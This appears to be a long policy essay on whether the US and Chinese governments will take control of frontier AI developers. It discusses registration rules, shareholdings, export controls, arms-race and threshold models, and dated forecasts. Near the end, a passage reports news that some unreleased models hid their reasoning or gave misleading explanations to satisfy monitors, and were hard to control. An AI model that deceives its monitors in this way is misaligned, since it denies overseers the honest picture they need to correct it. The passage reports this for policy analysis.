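The Manhattan Project is a counterexample to Thierer's argument, since it was run by the state and beat every rival. But its leaders knew what they had to build and could tell whether it worked. It also tried several ways of producing bomb material at once, with different companies in charge, so it kept some of the variety that Thierer values. AI developers have many customers and no agreed end goal, so his argument is stronger for AI in general than for a single military system.

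The journalist Vikram Khanna reaches a similar view in *Who should own AI?* (2026), a reply to two economists who compared AI to nuclear technology. He points out that a government can guard uranium, but know-how and open-weight models have already spread across borders. He expects state-run laboratories to be slower and perhaps safer. Someone who thinks the race is already too fast might see the slowness as a benefit if foreign developers slowed down too.

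Thierer also argues that companies would compete for political favours instead of customers. He cites Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the American airline regulator in the late 1970s. Kahn found that the agency protected existing airlines from competition, and he helped to abolish it. But those airlines were private companies under close regulation, so the example is evidence against licensing at least as much as against public ownership. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone, which would make it harder for officials to help particular companies.

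Thierer's argument about speech is probably his strongest. People increasingly get information from AI models, and a government that owned the main ones could influence what the public learns from them about politics. He gives the recent example of American officials who threatened broadcasters over coverage they disliked.

One reply is that public ownership can bring constitutional duties. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment binds Amtrak, a passenger railway created by Congress, because the government controls it. Users of a state-owned chatbot might therefore have free speech rights against its operator that a private company's customers don't have. But courts let the government choose its own message when it speaks, and they have not decided whose speech a chatbot's answers would be. Until they do, a state-owned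 developer would be much less dangerous to free speech if it had private competitors than if it had replaced them all.

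## China's control of its developers, and how the two states react to each other

China's government has not nationalised any leading AI developer either, although it would face far less resistance from courts and shareholders than an American president would. It controls its developers through smaller powers, some of which have no American equivalent.

### Registration and the Communist Party

A company must test a chatbot before registering it with China's internet regulator. The national standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions, covering risks such as political subversion and discrimination. At least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of forbidden questions. The tests also give the regulator some influence over training, because developers have to build the required refusals into their models.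 By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

The regulator continues to monitor companies after they register. In September 2026 it was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026).

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any company where at least three Party members work, and company law requires firms to support the organisation's activities. Alibaba has had a Party committee for many years. A committee can pass on what officials want and report back on what managers are doing, but outsiders know little about how these committees affect decisions about AI. There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a committee changing or blocking a model.

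### Small state shareholdings

The Chinese state has since acquired the kind of special management shares that Hogarth heard about in 2018. In April 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao models, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. In January 2023 a fund linked to the internet regulator took 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou. Both subsidiaries had links to online media, so officials probably wanted influence over content more than over AI research.

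The nearest case at a frontier developer is DeepSeek, which took outside money for the first time in June 2026. It raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including about 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Most other investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages and got no votes (The Decoder, *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, 2026). The exception was a state-backed AI fund, which invested directly, kept its voting rights and can sell at any time, while the others must hold their stakes for five years (The Paypers, *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, citing Reuters).

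The fund invested only about $150 million, for 0.3 percent of a company worth $50 billion. Liang owned nearly 90 percent before the deal, so the fund cannot outvote him, and none of these reports mentions a veto or a board seat. The fund had earlier planned to lead the round, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. A government determined to own DeepSeek would hardly have accepted such a small stake. But The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a second round of nearly $16 billion in October, so the state's holding is growing.

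### Chips and public customers

The state is also a customer of AI developers and a supplier of compute, which gives developers that are short of chips good reason to please it. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "AI civil servants" built on DeepSeek's models, and many other local governments adopted the models that spring. Officials have encouraged state-owned companies to build more computing centres, and the current five-year plan covers government purchases of computing services, according to The Cairo Review.

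The government also influences which chips developers use. In late 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* quotes Trump as saying in 2026 that China had mostly refused to let its companies buy Nvidia's H200 because "they want to develop their own". DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Adapting a model to different chips takes researchers' time, so this policy gives the state some influence over research direction.

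### Staff, foreign buyers and foreign money

Since early 2026, some senior staff at private developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials decide who needs approval based on the importance of their work, as well as rank and employer, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. By September, the rule also covered some executives' spouses and children.

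The government has also stopped a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes AI agents. Manus started in China but moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its Chinese workforce. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, announced that the state had prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. The official news report, Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), is one sentence long and gives no reason beyond "laws and regulations".

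The decision to block Meta's purchase of Manus relied on rules for reviewing foreign investment that took effect in 2021. Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported use of the rules to block a foreign purchase in AI. Zhou explains that regulators look at where a company's technology, data and staff came from, so Manus's new address in Singapore did not protect the deal. Manus says Meta had owned it since 29 December. In August, Manus announced its return to independence, and it had to delete data that some users had created since the sale (Zhang (2026), in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*).

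In April Bloomberg reported that regulators had told Moonshot and another start-up, StepFun, to refuse American money unless they had explicit approval, according to AsiaOne's *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports*. The planning agency replied in May that it had "never required Chinese technology companies not to accept foreign investment", according to The Standard's *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment, NDRC says*. Both accounts could be true if officials only advised the companies. A start-up can't easily challenge unwritten advice that officials deny giving, whereas a customer could take Anthropic's June letter to court.

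### The draft export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would ban exports of six and require a licence for the other 17. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, lists alternative triggers for the controls on the core technology of large models, including 10²⁶ training calculations and 2 trillion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are both large enough to be covered, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

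Lutnick's June letter stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models, even though they never received the weights. The Chinese draft would let foreigners keep using a restricted model through an app or website, but the developer would need a licence to hand over the model's weights. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports could get automatic licences. China would keep its foreign customers, and officials could still stop weights from leaving if they stopped making licences automatic.

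Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December. A temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies already applies, although Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes its scope as unsettled. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) quotes a social media account linked to state television as saying that the two companies completed the process within a week.

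### Why China might not need to nationalise

The Cairo Review argued in June 2026 that Americans who expect China to nationalise its developers overnight are mostly wrong. A government that can already influence a company's products, chips, staff and investors gains less by owning it. A takeover could also do harm, because the developers depend on young engineers who have other options, on quick decisions, and on researchers who share ideas with colleagues elsewhere. A state laboratory with plenty of chips could still fall behind if its best people left and the rest spent their time reporting to officials.

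However, steering can also drive people away. Engineers who want international careers may leave China before they become important enough to need permission. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, told ACS that the Chinese researchers who had recently gone home might have made "one way journeys". That prospect may discourage others abroad from returning.

The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which China's government might take harder measures. Some of them already hold in part.

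| Condition | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An indispensable developer resists state guidance | No public case |
| A model causes a major safety or political incident | No public case on that scale |
| War, a crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten compute | The United States tightened its chip rules in November |
| American developers reach a dangerous capability first, while Chinese firms' incentives differ from the state's | Partly met by Mythos and later models |
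| The state loses control of compute, for example to foreign data centres | Chinese companies rent chips abroad |

Even then, the Cairo Review article predicts tighter licensing, more Party involvement and limits on foreign access before any seizure. Events since June fit that prediction, as officials have added travel rules and drafted export controls but have not taken over a developer. But six months is a short test, and the government had begun discussing limits on foreign access at about the time the article appeared.

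The number of Chinese developers also supports the argument. In June investors valued Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, at $95 billion, DeepSeek at $59 billion, Moonshot at $30 billion and MiniMax at $18 billion, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Weighted by value, those four are equivalent to about three developers of equal size, and including Alibaba and ByteDance would raise the figure. If the Chinese government wanted one national champion, it has had plenty of chances to push them to merge. It may be waiting, however. China has let more than a hundred brands of electric car compete, and officials began to complain loudly about the price wars only after years of growth.

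### The two train makers

China has merged leading companies in other industries. In 2000 the government split its state-owned train maker into two companies, CNR and CSR, so that they would compete. They then undercut each other abroad, and in one Argentine tender CSR reportedly offered carriages at about half CNR's price. The two announced a merger in December 2014, and on 1 June 2015 they became CRRC, the largest train maker in the world. The state also split its main shipbuilder in 1999 and merged the two companies again in 2019.

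The train merger took about five months from announcement to completion. Competition with foreign companies was a main reason for it, and officials could make the same case for merging Chinese AI developers, which also undercut one another abroad. But the state already controlled both train makers. To merge DeepSeek with Moonshot, the state would have to win over or override Liang, Moonshot's founders and investors such as Alibaba. Even state-owned companies don't always merge when officials want them to. A plan to combine the carmakers Changan and Dongfeng, for example, fell apart in 2025.

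CRRC's foreign rivals responded by trying to grow as well. Germany's Siemens and France's Alstom agreed in 2017 to combine their train businesses, citing competition from CRRC, but the European Commission blocked the deal in 2019. Alstom bought the train business of Canada's Bombardier two years later. If Chinese AI developers merged, American companies might use a similar argument against their own antitrust authorities.

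### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, described how rivals respond to each other in *Generalized Foreign Politics* (1939). In his model of an arms race, each country arms faster the more its rival has, and more slowly the more it is already spending. The same equations can describe state control of AI developers. Let x be the American government's degree of control and y the Chinese government's, both on a scale from 0 to 100. Each year they change by

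change in x = ky − ax + g

change in y = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each government reacts to the other's control. The terms a and b measure the resistance to control within the United States and China respectively, from companies, courts and staff who leave. The terms g and h represent reasons for control unrelated to the rival, such as fear of cybercrime or a wish to censor.

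If ab is greater than kl, resistance outweighs reaction and the two levels settle at

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

If kl is greater than ab, each increase in control by one state provokes a larger increase by the other, until control reaches the top of the scale.

In an invented example, a and b are 0.5, g is 4, h is 12, and control starts at 10 in the United States and 30 in China. If k and l are 0.3, kl (0.09) is less than ab (0.25), so control settles at 35 in the United States and 45 in China. If k and l are 0.6, kl (0.36) is greater than ab, and control escalates.

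| Year | US, mild reaction | China, mild reaction | US, strong reaction | China, strong reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 18 | 30 | 27 | 33 |
| 2 | 22 | 32 | 37 | 45 |
| 3 | 25 | 35 | 49 | 57 |
| 5 | 28 | 38 | 77 | 85 |

In the strong case, China reaches 100 in the sixth year. If neither government reacted to the other, control would settle at 8 in the United States and 24 in China, so even mild reaction accounts for most of the American total. The settling points are also very sensitive to k and l near the threshold, and raising both from 0.3 to 0.4 moves them from 35 and 45 to 76 and 84.

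Nobody has measured these numbers for AI, and a single scale hides differences between kinds of control. A government might also respond to its rival's controls by loosening its own, so k or l could be negative, at least for foreign access. When Washington cuts off foreign users, Chinese open-weight models become more attractive to them, which gives China a reason to stay open. The state-linked account that announced DeepSeek's registration made a point of contrasting China's policy with American export bans.

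### Have the governments reacted to each other?

Several controls followed an act by the other country, but each has at least one other plausible cause.

| Control | What came before it abroad | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| China adds algorithms to its export list, 2020 | Trump threatens to ban TikTok | The list was 12 years old |
| China blocks the Manus sale, April 2026 | American limits on investment in Chinese AI, from 2025 | Loss of technology, data and staff |
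| China discusses limits on foreign access, summer 2026 | The June letter to Anthropic | Fear of what Mythos can do |
| China drafts AI export rules, October 2026 | The June letter to Anthropic | Work had begun by June; fear of misuse |
| The United States limits remote use of chips, November 2026 | Chinese companies rent chips abroad | The controversy over Nvidia's chief executive |

The 2020 TikTok case is probably the clearest example of one state reacting to the other. Selling TikTok would have meant handing over its recommendation algorithm, and within weeks of Trump's threat to ban the app, China gave itself the power to prevent that.

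The best evidence for 2026 is a July Reuters report, carried in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). It describes meetings between the Commerce Ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models. One source said officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology a national security offence. Two sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Mythos, an American model, could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. This worry is a reaction to the model and to what the US government might do with it. It is weaker evidence that China is reacting to American controls on developers, which is the reaction needed to apply Richardson's equations.

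The October draft looks even less like a reply to the June letter. Work on it began in the first half of the year, according to the account linked to state television, though the draft could have changed after June. The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on infrastructure and was not targeting any country. Chinese analysts told the state-run newspaper Global Times that China now exports technology as well as importing it and has to update its list (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant on China, thinks the changes go beyond routine maintenance because they cover industries where China has a growing advantage.

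Rivalry with other countries matters too. The draft also covered solar and biomedical technology, and days later China restricted exports of tunnel-boring machines. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* argues that these non-AI measures are a search for leverage, and that the controls on tunnel-boring machines most affect India, which is building tunnels near its disputed border with China.

The American chip rule of November responded to Chinese companies that had avoided earlier limits by renting computing power in other countries. It makes data centres and exporters check whether customers belong to Chinese state-owned enterprises, so Chinese state ownership does affect American policy. But according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy under Biden, attributes the rule to the controversy over Jensen Huang, who had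 resigned from Nvidia the week before. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was mainly about contract terms, and the shareholding talks were mainly about money. China's Foreign Ministry promised "necessary measures" in reply to the chip rule, so a clearer case of one state reacting to the other may follow.

The evidence suggests that both governments react more to what the other country's companies can do, or might take from them, than to how tightly the other government controls those companies. If so, faster progress in AI could increase state control in both countries without either government copying the other.

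Each state could react more strongly if it misreads the other's relationship with its developers. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts see the Pentagon dispute as proof that Washington won't let a company's values override national security, while many Americans regard Chinese developers as effectively nationalised. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that those developers are deeply involved with China's armed forces. A senior American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military, but an army can also download an open-weight model without its developer's help.

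Suppose, in the mild version of the example, that American officials always overestimate Chinese control by 15 points. American control then settles at 49 instead of 35, and Chinese control rises from 45 to 53 in response, although nobody in China misread anything. The Cairo Review proposes that the two governments discuss tests of dangerous capabilities, reports of accidents and advance notice of risky releases, which could correct some of these errors. It predicts that the planned talks will achieve little beyond crisis management, because American officials fear giving away technology and Chinese officials suspect that safety rules are meant to hold their country back.

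## Whether the change would be sudden

In Richardson's equations, state control rises a little every year. Real governments more often leave an industry alone while a danger grows, then intervene heavily all at once.

### A threshold for intervening

Suppose a government takes over AI developers once the probability of serious harm, p, times the size of that harm, L, exceeds the cost of intervening, C:

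pL > C

In an invented example, the harm would be $2 trillion, and a takeover would prevent all of it at a cost of $100 billion, counting compensation, lost investment and political trouble. Officials put the probability of the harm at 1 percent today and raise their estimate by a quarter of a percentage point every month.

| Month | Probability | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $20 billion | Do nothing |
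| 8 | 3% | $60 billion | Do nothing |
| 16 | 5% | $100 billion | Do nothing |
| 17 | 5.25% | $105 billion | Take over |

Policy stays the same for 16 months and then changes completely, although month 17 brings no more bad news than any earlier month. Outsiders who judge the government by its actions would have no warning. Wilson's seizure of the railways was a little like this, coming at two days' notice after months of congestion.

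A shock can bring the takeover forward. If an accident in month 8 doubled the estimate to 6 percent, the takeover would come nine months earlier. The cost of intervening, C, can also fall. If a crisis silenced the opposition in Congress and halved C, the threshold would drop to 2.5 percent, which the estimate passes in month 7.

Officials who decided to take control of one developer would probably decide the same about others with similar models, so several companies could lose their independence at once. Mergers can also combine several companies at once, because merging four of five rivals can be profitable when merging only two is not.

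A president, a congressional majority and the courts may each have a different threshold for accepting a takeover. If it needs all three, it has to wait for the most reluctant.

### The case for waiting

A government can't easily undo a takeover, because many of the staff and investors will have left by the time it hands the company back. Waiting for more information may therefore be worthwhile even after pL has passed C.

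Suppose a takeover still costs $100 billion. If nobody acts, officials expect $10 billion of harm in the next year. After that they expect either $170 billion or $50 billion, with equal probability, and by the end of the year they will know which. Acting now prevents $120 billion of expected harm, $10 billion in the first year and an average of $110 billion afterwards, for a net gain of $20 billion. If they wait, they do not prevent the first $10 billion, but they take over only in the $170 billion case. That gains them $70 billion half the time, or $35 billion on average, so waiting is better unless they expect more than $25 billion of harm during the year of waiting.

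Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck worked out a general version in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), for companies deciding whether to build something they could not resell. In their standard example, a company should invest only when the expected benefit is at least twice the cost. By that rule, the government in the first example would act when the probability passed 10 percent, in month 37 instead of month 17, but the change would be no smaller.

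Officials gain much less by waiting if they can reverse the measure. The June export-control letter took effect at once and lasted less than three weeks. On this reasoning, sudden orders should be much more common than sudden takeovers, as they have been in AI so far. Faster AI progress also weakens the case for waiting, because more can go wrong in a year.

### Powers that outlast a crisis

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government had grown in steps, a pattern he compared to a ratchet. In each emergency it took new powers and afterwards gave up many of them, but it stayed larger than it would have been without the emergency.

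Federal spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, then settled at about $3 billion by the mid-1920s, four times its 1916 level. Higher prices and interest on war debt explain much of the lasting increase. Higgs cared more about government authority than about budgets, and the railways illustrate his point. When Congress returned them to their owners in 1920, it also gave federal regulators power over minimum rates, new lines and share issues.

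The theory is hard to test because nobody knows how much the government would have grown without the crises. Some emergency powers do disappear. The United States, for example, dropped nearly all its price controls soon after the Second World War.

Anthropic's experience in June fits the ratchet fairly well, because its security commitments to the government outlasted the export controls. A ratchet could also make the next intervention cheaper. If trained staff and a legal precedent from the first one cut C from $100 billion to $60 billion, the threshold in the example would fall from 5 percent to 3 percent. But companies and legislators who expect a ratchet have more reason to fight the first intervention, which might delay it.

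### Sunk capital

The economist Raymond Vernon described another way slow change can lead to a seizure. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), he argued that a foreign company's bargain with a host government becomes obsolete once the company has built its mine or oilfield.

Suppose a mine costs $1 billion to build and then earns $200 million a year above its running costs for ten years. Ignoring interest, the company must keep at least $100 million a year to recover its investment, so before the mine is built the government can't demand more than the other $100 million. Once the mine exists, the company will keep working it for any profit at all, so the government can demand nearly the whole $200 million. Chile increased its demands on copper companies in this way. It agreed to buy 51 percent of the El Teniente mine in the 1960s, and in 1971 its Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the big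 mines.

Data centres partly fit Vernon's theory. The owner can't move the building or its electricity supply, or recover the money it has spent. But chips account for much of the cost and become outdated within a few years. A government that demanded too much from the owner would be left with old chips, so the owner regains some bargaining power each time it has to decide whether to buy new ones. Kobrin, a political scientist who tested Vernon's idea in 1987, found little sign of it in manufacturing, where companies keep bringing in new technology.

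Staff don't fit the comparison with mining at all, because they can leave. Model weights fit it partly, because the cost of training them is sunk and a government could copy them in hours, but they soon lose most of their value.

Vernon was also writing about foreign companies and poor countries. An American data centre in the Gulf is closer to his case than one in Texas, although a Gulf state that seized it would risk losing its supply of American chips. In the United States, the theory suggests that the government would be more likely to put pressure on the owners of data centres, perhaps through taxes or demands for priority use, than to seize the developers that rent them.

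### Waves of expropriation

Kobrin also counted how often developing countries had expropriated foreign-owned companies since 1960. If a government forced out the owners of one or more firms in the same industry in the same year, he counted that as one act. The yearly total rose from fewer than ten at the start of the 1960s to 83 in 1975, then fell to 17 in 1979. Minor (1994) continued the count for 1980 to 1992 and found the further decline Kobrin had expected.

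The acts were clustered by government as well as by year, with a few governments taking one industry after another and most seizing little or nothing. From 1960 to 1985 there were 598 acts in 79 countries, and 28 governments out of more than 300 carried out 374 of them. Those 28 averaged about 13 acts each, and the rest averaged fewer than one. One explanation, from the threshold model, is that a government that has already frightened off foreign investors has less to lose from the next seizure.

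Kobrin thought expropriation declined partly because governments had become better at taxing and regulating foreign companies, so they could control them without owning them. Minor added that many countries had begun to protect foreign investors and privatise state companies, and he thought expropriation was unlikely to increase again soon. It stayed uncommon for about another decade, until Bolivia and Venezuela took control of oil and gas businesses while prices were high.

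These counts are a poor guide to what a rich democracy would do with its own AI developers. They leave out domestic companies, count the seizure of one mine the same as the seizure of a whole banking industry, and don't record how much warning the owners had. Rich democracies have seized few foreign assets. When they have nationalised domestic companies, they have often done so by statute after an election, as Britain did from 1946 and France in 1982.

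Financial panics are the main exception. On 16 September 2008, a day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion in return for 79.9 percent of the company. The United States can therefore take over a very large company within days, at least when the company is about to collapse and asks for help.

### Escalation in stages

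The Cairo Review expects state control to grow in stages. In the first, which it calls visibility, the government uses tests, incident reports and disclosure of large computing clusters to learn what developers are building. In the second, conditional permission, officials gain a say over risky releases, who may use a model and whether its weights can leave the company. In the third, operational integration, developers do classified work, depend on military contracts and get priority for chips and electricity. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if those stages fall short or there is a crisis.

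Kalash similarly argues that nationalisation usually begins with shareholdings, subsidies and vetoes, and that by this definition it has already begun. This definition is much broader than the word's usual meaning, since it would also cover most defence contractors.

The threshold model can also produce change in stages if officials have several measures available and choose the one with the largest net benefit. An example can use the same $2 trillion harm and the same rise in probability as before.

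| Measure | Share of harm prevented | Cost | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early testing | 20% | $4 billion | 1% to 2% |
| Authority over releases | 60% | $20 billion | 2% to 10% |
| Takeover | 100% | $100 billion | Above 10% |

Officials now start testing in month 1, take authority over releases in month 5, and don't take over the developers until month 37. Without the option of taking authority over releases, they would go straight from testing to a takeover in month 21, once the probability passed 6 percent, so the option delays the takeover by 16 months. If that is roughly right, people who want to avoid nationalisation have a reason to support a well-designed authority over releases, and blocking every moderate measure makes a sudden takeover more likely. The argument is weaker if authority over releases prevents only a little harm, because it would then delay the takeover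 much less.

The stages have come out of order and at an uneven pace. On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an order with a 90-day window for reviewing new models. He cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks called to argue that the order would slow American developers against China (Buntz, 2026, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). The voluntary 30-day order followed on 2 June, and the letter to Anthropic soon after.

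According to two unnamed people quoted in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), by mid-July the administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) describes the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government.

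If CNBC's sources were right, the government went from voluntary testing to something close to authority over releases in about six weeks. That would be a sudden change in control over two of the leading developers, even though each step was small compared with a takeover.

The White House finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether developers may still share models with other governments. Secret rules make sudden change more likely, because officials can alter them without a public debate.

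### The four triggers

At least one of The Cairo Review's four triggers for a move to the third stage or beyond had clearly happened by early December 2026.

| Trigger | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold | Met, for cybersecurity |
| Officials learn too late about a training run or a jump in capability | No public case |
| The armed forces come to depend on frontier models | Partly met |
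| A shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a large loophole in chip controls | Partly met |

Mythos was an early version of the first trigger, and OpenAI's Astra is a clearer one. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced at the start of September that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI still planned to release the model widely, but would at first limit the most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers. The government did not take over OpenAI in response.

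On the third trigger, The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. Trump also signed a directive on 5 June to get the most advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence staff. But the Pentagon had given its offices only 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so it evidently believed it could replace any single supplier. The Pentagon may depend on frontier models in general without depending on any one company, which gives it less reason to seize one.

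Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in other countries counts towards the fourth trigger. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this in November, and a week later it put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These measures affected chip sellers and data centres, and American developers kept their independence.

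So far, the triggers have led to more control but no seizures, as The Cairo Review predicted. Its theory is hard to disprove, though, because it sets no dates and allows for nationalisation after a bad enough crisis. It also predicts that control will grow more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation, which suggests many abrupt steps.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

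The second trigger, loss of visibility, may deserve the most attention. In August Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data but which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell, so keeping a model internal is not in itself a sign of danger.

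A later, more alarming Axios report, on 24 November, cited more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. In tests, some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that staff had sometimes found it impossible to control the systems.

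OpenAI responded to the concerns by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to reporters, but more than two dozen sources is still a lot.

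Authority over releases gives a government no control over a model its developer never releases. If the most dangerous models stay inside the companies, worried officials will want inspectors there or power over training, both of which are larger steps than delaying a launch. An official who learned from a news report that a company could not control its own model might also raise their estimate of p sharply in one day.

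Some attempts to close this gap have begun. On 3 December the White House met six companies that had signed its AI accord, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors who work for the companies probably give the government less information than its own inspectors would. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

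### Dated predictions

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) contains the best-known prediction of a sudden change. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 there would be some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence. The developers would join more or less voluntarily, perhaps under contracts like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. He compared the likely mood to early 2020, when Washington went within weeks from largely ignoring Covid to spending more than a tenth of national income on it.

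His forecast has two years left. He was right that national security officials would become much more involved as models improved. But no project has absorbed the developers, and the Genesis Mission is not intended to.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the US government forms a close partnership with the leading developer by 2027, which gives it control over important decisions about training and release. The government's role in releases during 2026 makes that look less far-fetched, although it has no comparable control over training. The scenario has been less accurate about China. In it, Beijing starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and pools the work of Chinese developers, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are still competing.

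*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether a single actor dominates its development. In "Plateau", progress stalls by late 2026 and investors lose interest, which is close to the opposite of what happened. In "Big AI", a few companies tighten their hold on the market from 2027 after Washington moves to restrict open models, and in one ending even governments can't challenge them. It is too early to judge that scenario. CFG offered all five as ways to test policies rather than predict events.

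In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher made the looser prediction that light regulation would not last, because governments would get more involved as AI became important to armies and economies. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt AI development. Their prediction has held up well, but they did not predict how quickly governments would get involved. A national project is one of several alternatives they consider.

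### Putting numbers on a government project

The most careful estimate comes from a workshop that Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy gave an average 34 percent chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by 2035. The organisers counted a project as government-led only if the government both decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

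| How the government would do it | Probability |
|---|---|
| Lead a group of laboratories | 14% |
| Hire one private contractor | 9% |
| Build it in a government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalise a company partway through | 4% |
| Compel a company by law | 3% |

The last two are the most abrupt and together make up only about a fifth of the total. Several participants thought that AI might advance too fast for a slow government to organise a project. One thought a sudden disaster might lead to nationalisation, while another replied that officials would probably know enough about the companies' progress to avoid being surprised. The reports of withheld models slightly weaken that reply.

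The participants were very unsure, with an average range of 11 to 61 percent, and three hours of discussion hardly changed their views. Historical cases were little help to them, because the answer depends heavily on which group of cases AI belongs to. Anderson-Samways and Delaney compiled 35 past American innovations in five groups and found that the government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects but only 23 percent of the earlier advances in AI. Weighting all five groups equally gives 59 percent.

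Government control could also become very strong without counting as a project. A presidential power to halt training runs would not meet the definition on its own, nor would a law making a company hand over a copy of its model, but the two together could. Amodei's proposal includes the first power, and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill comes close to the second. Congress could therefore create something like a government-led project by passing two ordinary laws, without buying or merging any companies.

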